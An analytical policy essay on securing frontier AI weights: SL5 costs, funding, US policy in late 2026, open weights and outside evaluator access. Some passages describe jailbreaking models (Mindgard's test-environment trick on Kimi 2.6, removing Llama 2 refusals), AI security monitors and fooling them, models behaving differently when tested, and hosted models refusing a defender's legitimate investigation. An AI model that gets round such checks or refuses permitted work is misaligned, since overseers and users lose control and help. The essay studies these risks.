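### Buying the slow items first

Nevo recommends that developers create "optionality", which means developing the means to reach SL5 without necessarily using them all straight away. He argues that this doesn't in itself slow AI development. RAND normally advises developers to finish one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says that those that need to move up several levels within a few years may have to start on the higher levels' measures that take longest in parallel.

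The items to buy early are those that more money can't hurry later:

- shielding, suitable rooms and a defensible layout in data centres that the developer is going to build anyway
- security features in the next generations of chips, agreed with the manufacturers
- a vetting system, with enough people who have been through it to run a secure site
- research on the unsolved problems
- a small pilot site that runs finished models

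Other parts of SL5 can wait until the warning comes, including moving researchers onto a closed network, banning interactive programming near the weights and requiring two people in every guarded room. These measures disrupt everyday research the most, so postponing them avoids that disruption as well as the expense. If the slow items are ready, the remaining preparation takes about six months. A year's warning then leaves six months to spare, and a three-month warning leaves the developer exposed for only three months.

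The pilot site is probably the best first purchase. Nevo suggests that government departments build such sites to test equipment and train staff. The sites could also house a model found after training to need SL5, which would shorten the period in which the model was easy to steal.

Early buying wastes money only if the need never arises, because otherwise the developer would have bought the same things later. Let C be the cost of the slow items, D the expected damage that they prevent by closing the gap, and p the probability that the need arises while they are ready and still usable. With a start in January 2027, that might mean between 2030 and 2035. Early buying pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected waste:

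p × D > (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slow items cost $1 billion, the two exposed years would raise the chance of theft by 40 percentage points, and a theft would do $20 billion of damage. D is then $8 billion, and buying the slow items early is worthwhile if p is above 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%. Buying all of SL5 early for $6 billion would prevent the same damage, but is worthwhile only if p is above 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%. The true second threshold is higher, because the calculation leaves out the research lost by working under SL5 rules for years before it was necessary.

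Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of needing SL5 in the early 2030s should therefore buy the items with long lead times now and leave the rest for later, even if they don't believe the companies' forecasts.

### Reasons to wait

The sceptics mainly worry that early designs will become obsolete, that the money will be wasted, and that AI will soon make security work much faster. Each of these would raise the probability of need at which buying early is worth the cost. The table shows this using the same invented costs.

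| Assumption | Slow items only | Whole of SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11% | 43% |
| Half the protection proves obsolete | 20% | 60% |
| A 50% chance that AI makes the early purchases unnecessary | 22% | 86% |
| Both of these | 40% | Never pays |
| The developer counts only a tenth of the damage | 56% | 88% |

Obsolescence is a serious risk for chips, which developers replace every few years, and for any detailed design based on a draft standard. Walls, power supplies, guards and vetted staff stay useful for longer, so a developer can limit the loss by paying for those first and testing the rest at a pilot site. Discussions with chip makers may also stay useful from one generation of chips to the next, even though each chip needs its own security features.

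Finding other uses for what the developer buys partly answers the worry about wasted money. Nevo expects pilot sites to handle sensitive work for government clients, and a developer could use shielded rooms to protect a model at SL4. If the developer could recover a quarter of the $1 billion when the need never came, the threshold would fall from 11% to about 9%. The objection is much stronger for a single company because, as Nevo points out, companies bear only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises their systems. A company that counts a tenth of the damage needs a probability above 56% before it buys even the slow items, so it could sensibly wait when its government would want it to start. Deciding when to start therefore also involves deciding who should pay.

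The argument from AI labour deserves the most attention. According to Shlegeris (2024), in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, people who worry about protecting the most powerful models tend to forget that the developer will have those models to help with the protecting. His essay, which Redwood Research published, is about work that AI could do inside a company because it would take too many trustworthy people. He describes four uses:

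- An AI system reads every command that an employee types, blocks the most suspicious ones and alerts another person. It marks less suspicious ones for review without telling the employee.
- Employees lose the power to type certain commands at all. They describe what they need in English and an AI system does it, which makes it harder to hide a malicious effect in carefully written code.
- AI writes the long, exact lists of what each program and person may do. Software that enforces such lists already exists, but setting it up is so tedious that few organisations outside the military use it.
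- AI investigates suspicious events that a human team would never have time to examine.

A spy might trick the AI guard into approving a theft, as people already trick models into answering forbidden questions. Shlegeris replies that an attack that works only on the hundredth attempt is no use to a spy whom the company catches and dismisses after the first. He admits that spies could practise at home on public models. He is "very unsure" whether these techniques would radically reduce the overall risk, and doesn't claim an airtight case that SL5 will become trivial.

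His argument covers employees and outsiders who impersonate them, which is a large part of the threat. It applies much less to the slow items. Suppose construction, chip manufacture and legal changes take two of the three years of preparation, and engineering takes one. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, preparation falls from three years to 2.1. With a year's warning, a developer that waited for proof would still be exposed for 1.1 years. But if it already had the buildings, chips and staff, engineering would be most of what remained, and AI might cut the final six months to a few weeks. The prospect of AI labour is therefore a good reason to postpone work such as rewriting software and setting permissions, but not to postpone the buildings and chips.

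Attackers will have AI too. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* predicts enormous benefits from models that find and fix software flaws, but warns that attackers can use the same knowledge to exploit them. Nevo thinks attackers may benefit sooner, because defenders have to evaluate, approve and coordinate new tools before using them on critical systems.

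The plan also depends on how hard alignment is. Shlegeris deliberately assumes that the AI guards aren't trying to undermine security, and says that a developer worried about disloyal models would need further measures, mostly sting operations. If alignment is easy, the assumption is reasonable, and AI could replace much of the slow and expensive vetting of people. If alignment is hard, the most capable model might be the one the guards are there to stop, and the developer would have to rely on older, weaker models that it trusts more. A developer that doesn't know which case applies shouldn't count on AI labour to close a gap of a year or more.

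A developer can test part of the argument now. Shlegeris asks whether these methods would work if today's models were the most trusted ones anybody would ever have. The developer could have an existing model review its engineers' commands for a few months, then hire a skilled outside team to try to steal a fake copy of the weights without the model catching them. The test would cost far less than a shielded building and would show how much of the preparation could safely wait.

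## What it costs and who pays

The costs of $1 billion and $6 billion in the calculations above were illustrations, because public figures for the price of SL5 are few and rough. Strong security also slows research, limits how a developer can use its chips and places heavy demands on its staff, and these effects are harder to measure than the expense.

| Cost | What it consists of | How well a developer can measure it |
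|---|---|---|
| Money | Buildings, guards, equipment, security staff | Well, if it subtracts what an ordinary data centre would have cost |
| Research speed | Waiting for approvals, experiments that nobody runs | Poorly: it can count hours of waiting, but not ideas that people dropped |
| Computing flexibility | Chips that it can't combine, software that it can't change quickly | Fairly well, in idle chips and longer training runs |
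| Staff | Vetting, restrictions on private life, people who leave | Partly: it can count resignations, but not people who never applied |

### Estimates of the money

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division. He said the estimate wasn't well calibrated, and he didn't break it down. At that share, a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, chips and products would need another $5 billion for security, bringing its total to $15 billion. If it couldn't raise the money, it would have to cut everything else to about $6.7 billion.

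Nevo wrote that building full-scale, government-owned SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. He didn't itemise this figure or say how many sites it would cover. It probably includes much that any AI data centre needs, such as chips and power supplies. The cost of security is only what an SL5 site costs beyond the price of an ordinary one. If an ordinary site cost $24 billion and an SL5 version cost $30 billion, security would account for $6 billion, a fifth of the total.

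Staff numbers give another rough measure. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, and was due to double soon after. The Indian Express, citing one unnamed source, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Nobody can convert that into dollars without knowing the total number of engineers. The move came a few weeks after the Hacktron and Hugging Face break-ins, so it probably wasn't aimed at weight theft alone.

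### How much slowing a developer can afford

Anthropic delayed training by more than a month, one of the few public examples of time lost to security. That happened once, whereas SL5 would slow research every day. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming near the weights and hold all outside data in a separate area until automated checks had cleared it. People would review some or all of what the checks flagged. A researcher who wanted to try a new public dataset would have to wait for it to be cleared.

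The limit on outgoing data also hinders research. The draft suggests staying under it by removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting less capable models carry it out. Researchers who study why a model misbehaved may need that reasoning, and weaker models will probably make more mistakes. If alignment is hard, some of the work that SL5 slows down will be safety research.

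In the earlier example, a developer needs five months for safety work. Without protection, the chance of theft is 30%, and a theft leaves time for only one month of that work. The developer therefore gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 months of safety work on average. Protection that cuts the chance of theft to 10% raises the average to 4.6 months, a gain of 0.8 months. But if protection also makes research 10% slower for a year, the developer loses 1.2 months of its lead over rivals that don't slow down, which is more than it gained.

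| Lead without a theft | Average safety work without protection | With protection that doesn't slow research | With protection and a 1.2-month slowdown | Slowdown that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.8 months | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 5 months | 3.8 months | 4.6 months | 3.5 months | 0.9 months |

A developer with two months to spare can absorb the slowdown from securing its weights, but one with nothing to spare ends up with less time for safety than if it had left them poorly protected. This comparison counts only the benefit to the developer's lead. Protection would also prevent some misuse, which might justify it.

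### Keeping the chips in one place

When many chips train one model, each processes some of the examples, and after every small step the chips combine the weight changes they have calculated. Linking several sites lets a developer use more chips for one model than a single site can power.

The draft SL5 standard would make this very difficult because it bars developers from directly networking enclaves at different sites and requires them to move large amounts of data between those enclaves on encrypted drives.

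A courier delivering ten terabytes in 12 hours matches a connection of about 1.9 gigabits a second, so the problem is the delay rather than the amount of data. With one delivery a day, a 90-day training run could combine the sites' results only about 90 times. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day. This seems more plausible for reinforcement learning than for other kinds of training, because a model can spend hours attempting tasks at each site before it needs an update.

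How much a developer loses depends on where its chips are. A company with its chips spread equally over four sites could use only a quarter of them for its largest run, which would then take four times as long. The other chips could still run smaller experiments or serve customers with less sensitive models. A company with most of its chips at one site would lose much less. The rule may change, since Thiergart and colleagues list the safety of long-distance connections as an open question and invite evidence on it.

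RAND proposes running finished models at sites with limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry, which makes the sites less flexible. If somebody found a way to run the model at half the cost, the operators would keep paying the old price until they had approved the software change. This may matter little to an emergency service that needs a trustworthy model.

### What the staff give up

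Everyone in the draft's five grades of trust would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Ladish listed some of the government's questions, which cover debts, gambling, past relationships and foreign contacts. The company would screen people in the lowest grade again every 18 months, and those in higher grades more often. From the third grade up, staff would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth grade adds a requirement to give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves.

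These forms would also be worth stealing, because spies could use the answers for blackmail. The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management was so damaging partly because it included answers of this kind. A company that collects the forms to keep out spies therefore has to guard them well.

The law may not allow all of this. Employment law limits screening, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether the monitoring they want is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

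Guarded rooms also need many staff. Two people of the highest grade must be present at all times, so one room in constant use needs 336 hours of their time a week (2 × 168). That takes at least nine people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays and illness. Lower-grade staff and visiting technicians would need an escort from the same small group.

Some researchers would probably leave a company that adopted strict rules to protect its weights. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract employees and partly because it helps produce new ideas. If only one company adopts strict rules, its researchers can easily move to a rival and take their knowledge of its methods with them, so the rules could speed up the spread of algorithmic insights.

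### Why a company buys too little

A company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime. The flaw would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. He adds that a company falls behind its competitors if it alone invests heavily in security.

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on protection that prevents $4 billion of expected damage, a tenth of which would have fallen on the developer itself. The world gains $3 billion, but the developer loses $600 million. If the protection also slows the developer's research and customers move to a faster rival, costing it $500 million in profits, its total loss is $1.1 billion. A rule that binds both companies would prevent most of the lost profits, but the developer would still lose the $600 million and so have a reason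 to lobby against the rule. A $600 million subsidy would cover that loss but not the lost profits.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. He is one former employee, and OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by saying that it invests heavily in security. Its transfer of engineers in August suggests that frightening events over a summer can change a company's priorities. But an undetected theft would not create the same pressure as a break-in that outsiders publicise.

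Companies' published plans also suggested that they would do too little. When Nevo wrote his proposal, Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's plan, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, and both may have changed their plans since.

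Ladish called the situation a tragedy of the commons, because even if a few companies pay for strong security, others probably won't. This matters a great deal when several companies have similar models, as the leading American developers do. Suppose three companies each face a 30% chance of theft, and strong protection cuts a company's chance to 10%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that somebody obtains a leading model is:

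| Companies with strong protection | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 56% |
| Two | 43% |
| All three | 27% |

The first company's spending lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and the third company's by 16, so each company's protection is worth more when the others have it too. The first company's spending probably lowers the risk by less than the table shows, because a thief who can choose will target one of the other two. The Institute for Security and Technology says that reaching SL5 without giving up productivity and national competitiveness requires "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, data centre operators and governments.

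### Ways to pay

The case for companies paying for SL3 is strong, because developers have their own reasons to stop criminals and dishonest employees, and most of the measures are available now. Companies also have the staff to do the work. Ladish thought most of the best defensive security engineers work at technology companies, and that limits on public-sector pay make it hard for government to hire them away.

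Companies can't buy everything that SL4 and SL5 require. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack AI companies' defences every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and real employees' credentials. He also wants intelligence agencies to warn companies of plots against them, and to speed up clearances so that key staff can read the warnings. This would cost much less than building data centres, but it would occupy scarce experts and might expose methods that the agencies prefer to keep secret. Companies would also be showing their weaknesses to spy agencies, which would worry anyone who fears that the developer's own government might steal the weights.

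The government could also pay as a customer, by requiring strong security in its contracts and accepting a higher price. A contract might also give the developer access to restricted equipment. Thiergart and colleagues note that only the government and its contractors can use the NSA's best-certified encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories. But a contract may protect only the copy of the weights that an agency uses, in which case a thief could still steal the one at the training site.

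The contract would also need to define weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training) and training runs as critical data. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data centre standards don't do this, so an agency that simply required one of them might not protect the weights. In July, NIST (2026) put three possible replacements on the agenda of one workshop: the draft SL5 standard, RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from CAISI.

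Mandatory standards deal with the race most directly, because no company loses customers to a domestic rival that skips the security work. But foreign rivals don't have to comply, so a rule that slowed every American developer by 10% would shorten the United States' lead over China by 1.2 months each year. Security also has large fixed costs. A $1 billion programme is 2.5% of a $40 billion budget but half of a $2 billion one, so a rule for everyone could drive out smaller developers and concentrate control of AI in a few companies.

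Fist and colleagues say AI policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A shared security standard meets this condition because cautious developers are no longer the only ones paying for security. Fist and colleagues also say a policy should be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. Requiring SL3 would probably meet this condition. Requiring SL5 of every leading developer today would not, but requiring them to include shielding in new buildings might.

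People also disagree about who is responsible for securing AI laboratories. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If that is right, taxpayers should probably pay at least part of the cost, as they do for other defences against foreign states.

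The argument for making companies pay is that they chose to build a dangerous product and will profit from it, and that public money could go to measures they would have bought anyway. Public funding is easiest to defend for the part of the cost that exceeds the company's own benefit ($600 million in the example) and for things that serve every developer, such as test sites and research on secure chips. If the state pays for much more than that, it will probably want more control over the models.

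### American policy in December 2026

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities, and nothing in it may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts set 90 days, and describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

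The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system on 13 October, when the administration had not yet published its framework. Ten days after signing the order, the government also forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. But that intervention concerned who could use the models, and the reviews under the order examine what a model can do, so a developer could cooperate fully and still store its weights badly.

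The administration has done more about standards. Its AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's draft guidance carries this out, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic, voluntary recommendations. Jay Clayton, who runs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for planning responses to threats from very advanced AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. He could choose to include weight theft in that work.

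The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and will take control of Congress in January. Many voters said that AI influenced their choice, but it is still unclear what form AI policy will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The most active effort it describes is a push from both parties to tighten chip export controls in the annual defence bill. Such controls would make a stolen model less useful to China without making it harder to steal.

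The main bills on advanced models deal with testing them and shutting them down:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says that a release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. The reviews would look for dangerous hacking and weapons abilities. If access ever meant handing over the weights, the NSA would have another copy to protect.
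- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

Thresholds like those in the second bill would spare small companies the fixed costs of a security mandate. But the bill covers only systems that developers offer to outsiders, so a security rule copied from it would leave out unreleased models, which are often the ones most worth stealing. Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to fix their vulnerability to theft before training more powerful models. That requirement comes closer to what a weight security mandate would need.

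MeriTalk also reports that Senate appropriators want more money and protection for staff at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Nevo would ask to help AI companies screen employees. That would be modest public funding for AI security, since the agency also helps defend water systems, hospitals and power grids.

States may act sooner. In November a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent audits and state standards for AI safety and security, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill doesn't list security standards among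 the barred subjects, so California might still be able to set them. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but the new text had not appeared a week later.

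## Keeping openness and research access

Strong security can also stop people outside the company from downloading a model, studying it or finding out that something has gone wrong with it.

Arguments about how security limits openness and research access often merge the question of whether a developer may publish a model's weights with the question of whether weights it keeps private need protection from theft. A company can answer yes to both, and several in effect do. For example, Google and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, and both keep their strongest models closed.

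Theft doesn't give universities and small companies the access that publication would, because only the thief gets a copy. A developer that plans to publish its weights also needs to protect them until release. For example, a thief who had taken GLM-5.3 at the start of Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing it would have had the model without the later changes to its safety controls.

### The case for publishing

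The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July, when some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 70, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI signed late and Anthropic didn't sign.

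The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep their data on their own machines. They add that competition lowers prices, and that relying on only a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can break in ways outsiders can't detect. Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, and cloud companies rent out the servers.

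Most of the economic argument doesn't depend on publishing the strongest models. The signatories recommend efficient, specialised models for everyday work and frontier models only for problems that need them. A hospital that wants to sort its records on its own computers can usually do so with a model somewhat weaker than the best.

The argument about research has better support. Researchers could measure how cheaply someone can remove a model's safeguards because Meta and Zhipu had published the weights. In another case, the security firm Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, interfering with its standing instructions and persuading it that it was running in a safe test environment. According to CBS News, the model then produced recipes for chemical weapons and wrote instructions for a second AI agent with even fewer restrictions.

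Mindgard told Moonshot what it had found and had heard nothing back when the article appeared. Even a prompt response would have helped only later versions. Open weights make faults easier to find but harder to correct, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

The clearest example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading models hosted by their developers. Investigators had to submit many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

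Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". To address its difficulty, a developer could give vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does for the partners who use Mythos 5, though the evidence would still have to go to the developer's servers. Another option is an open model, which avoids this. GLM-5.2 was enough for the job although it was months behind the best closed models. The case therefore supports having good open models available but gives little reason to publish the newest ones.

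### Why publication is riskier at high capability

Even the letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

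Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. By contrast, a company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it. Delaying publication is therefore more useful for hacking abilities than for biological ones, because defenders can use the delay to fix flaws but can't prepare for a virus nobody has made yet.

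Anthropic sells closed models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most instructive event of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face, didn't involve open weights. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe, but it doesn't answer the point that released weights can't be recalled. OpenAI could stop its own agents, which nobody could have done with copies running on strangers' computers.

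A simple calculation shows how much recall is worth. Suppose a developer could publish now or spend six more months testing. Let B be the benefit of publishing six months earlier, p the chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, f the share of such abilities that six months of tests would reveal, and H the harm if people get the model anyway. Waiting is better when:

p × f × H > B

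With invented figures of $300 million for B, 80% for f and $10 billion for H, waiting is better if p is above 3.75%. If the developer offered the model only through its own servers, it could withdraw the model once the danger became clear. H might then be $1 billion, which would raise the threshold to 37.5%. A developer can therefore reasonably sell access to a model whose weights it isn't yet confident enough to publish.

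If alignment is hard, a published model may have hidden goals that its developer missed, and no one can recall the model once it is public. But publishing it also gives more people the chance to find those goals, which matters most if the developer is careless.

### Research that needs more than a chat window

Outsiders can learn a lot by asking a model questions, but much less than the public might suppose. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings researchers tested. Some important research needs deeper access, and high security makes that research harder in various ways.

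Interpretability researchers record activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces as the model runs. Activations take up far more space than text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 1,000-token document generates 2 gigabytes of activations. Under a limit of 5 gigabytes a year, the strictest considered earlier, researchers could send out the activations for only two such documents a year. They would have to analyse the rest inside the guarded network and take out only their conclusions. That would work for a method the security team has already approved, but it would be slow for somebody trying a new idea every day.

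Fine-tuning tests train a model further to see how easily someone could strip its safeguards or bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The researcher has to change the weights, and each test creates a new copy that may be more dangerous than the original, so the copy needs at least the same protection. Testing models with weaker safeguards also has risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

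Independent evaluators may need checkpoints, training data, hidden reasoning and conversations with staff to judge whether a model only appears well behaved. A rival would also want to steal much of this. An employee can accept the screening and approved programs that SL3 requires, but a university researcher with a two-month project probably can't.

If alignment is hard, strong security could do the most damage to safety by shutting out the people most likely to notice a hidden fault. The developer can avoid this by building in a way for outsiders to work on the model.

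### Four ways to let researchers in

| Form of access | What outsiders can study | Security it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller models | Anything, including the weights | Any level, since the strongest weights stay private | Findings may not hold for stronger models |
| Secure remote access | Behaviour, and internals through approved tools | Up to SL4 | Each connection is another way in |
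| Visits to the developer's premises | Models, code and documents on company machines | Any level, with escorts | Short visits by few people |
| Evaluators embedded for months | The same, plus how staff make decisions | Any level, after vetting | The evaluators depend on the company's cooperation |

Older and smaller models are the cheapest option and should be the default for university research. Some findings from them carry over well to more capable models. Researchers removed Llama 2's refusals in 2023, and GLM-5.3 had the same general weakness three years later. Research on deception may carry over badly, because a model may need considerable ability to recognise a test and behave differently in one.

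Light forms of remote access are already common. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and arranged a broad set of them for GPT-5, covering subjects such as deception and hacking. A deeper form would let evaluators send programs to run beside the model and receive limited results. Confidential computing could hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. But the draft SL5 standard allows no connection to an outside network, which would rule out remote access to the models that most need outside scrutiny.

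For those models, evaluators have to work on site. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sending one researcher to see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had company escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

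Despite those precautions, the evaluators found several vulnerabilities in three weeks. The restrictions on publication were a bigger problem. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators spend longer inside a company and see more of how it operates. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the tools as broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

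According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator to have reached the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and the others have fewer rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do limited reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval.

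OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will check the quality of alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each needs.

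Critics compared this with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

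The engagements are also short. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Apollo's team of six has four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, an improvement on the terms of the summer pilot.

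Some of these limits have a security reason, since the Slack channels that intruders reached at OpenAI and Anthropic contain know-how that rivals want. But thousands of employees already have access to such systems, so a few vetted evaluators add little risk if they use company devices. Anthropic's arrangement fits the security problem better because it withholds the architecture, which a rival could use, but lets evaluators see most of the information relevant to risk.

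The companies also worry about evaluators moving between laboratories. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with the negotiations, who said the measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but make evaluators scarcer, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. If three companies each needed six evaluators, the rule would require 18 people, whereas nine might be enough if they could split their time between companies.

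The same two people said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. Information that a company considers a trade secret can also be the evidence that a model is dangerous. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, evaluators will sometimes know of a danger and be unable to explain it. An outside arbitrator with the right clearance could settle these disputes without publishing the secret.

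### Secrecy and people who report problems

Security rules reduce how many people know what a company is doing, and therefore how many might object. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous practice has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of a report is about 98%. If only 20 know, it falls to about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other. The effect would be strongest in the kind of closed programme that SL5 requires.

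OpenAI's history shows that confidentiality can discourage people from speaking even without strict weight security. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said that in May 2024 the company removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to cancel stock options it had already granted.

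Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 concerned security itself. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, and that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. He also said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

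OpenAI accepted that he had raised security concerns but denied that they led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Later reports of staff complaints about weak controls make the memo's criticism more believable, but they don't show why the company dismissed him.

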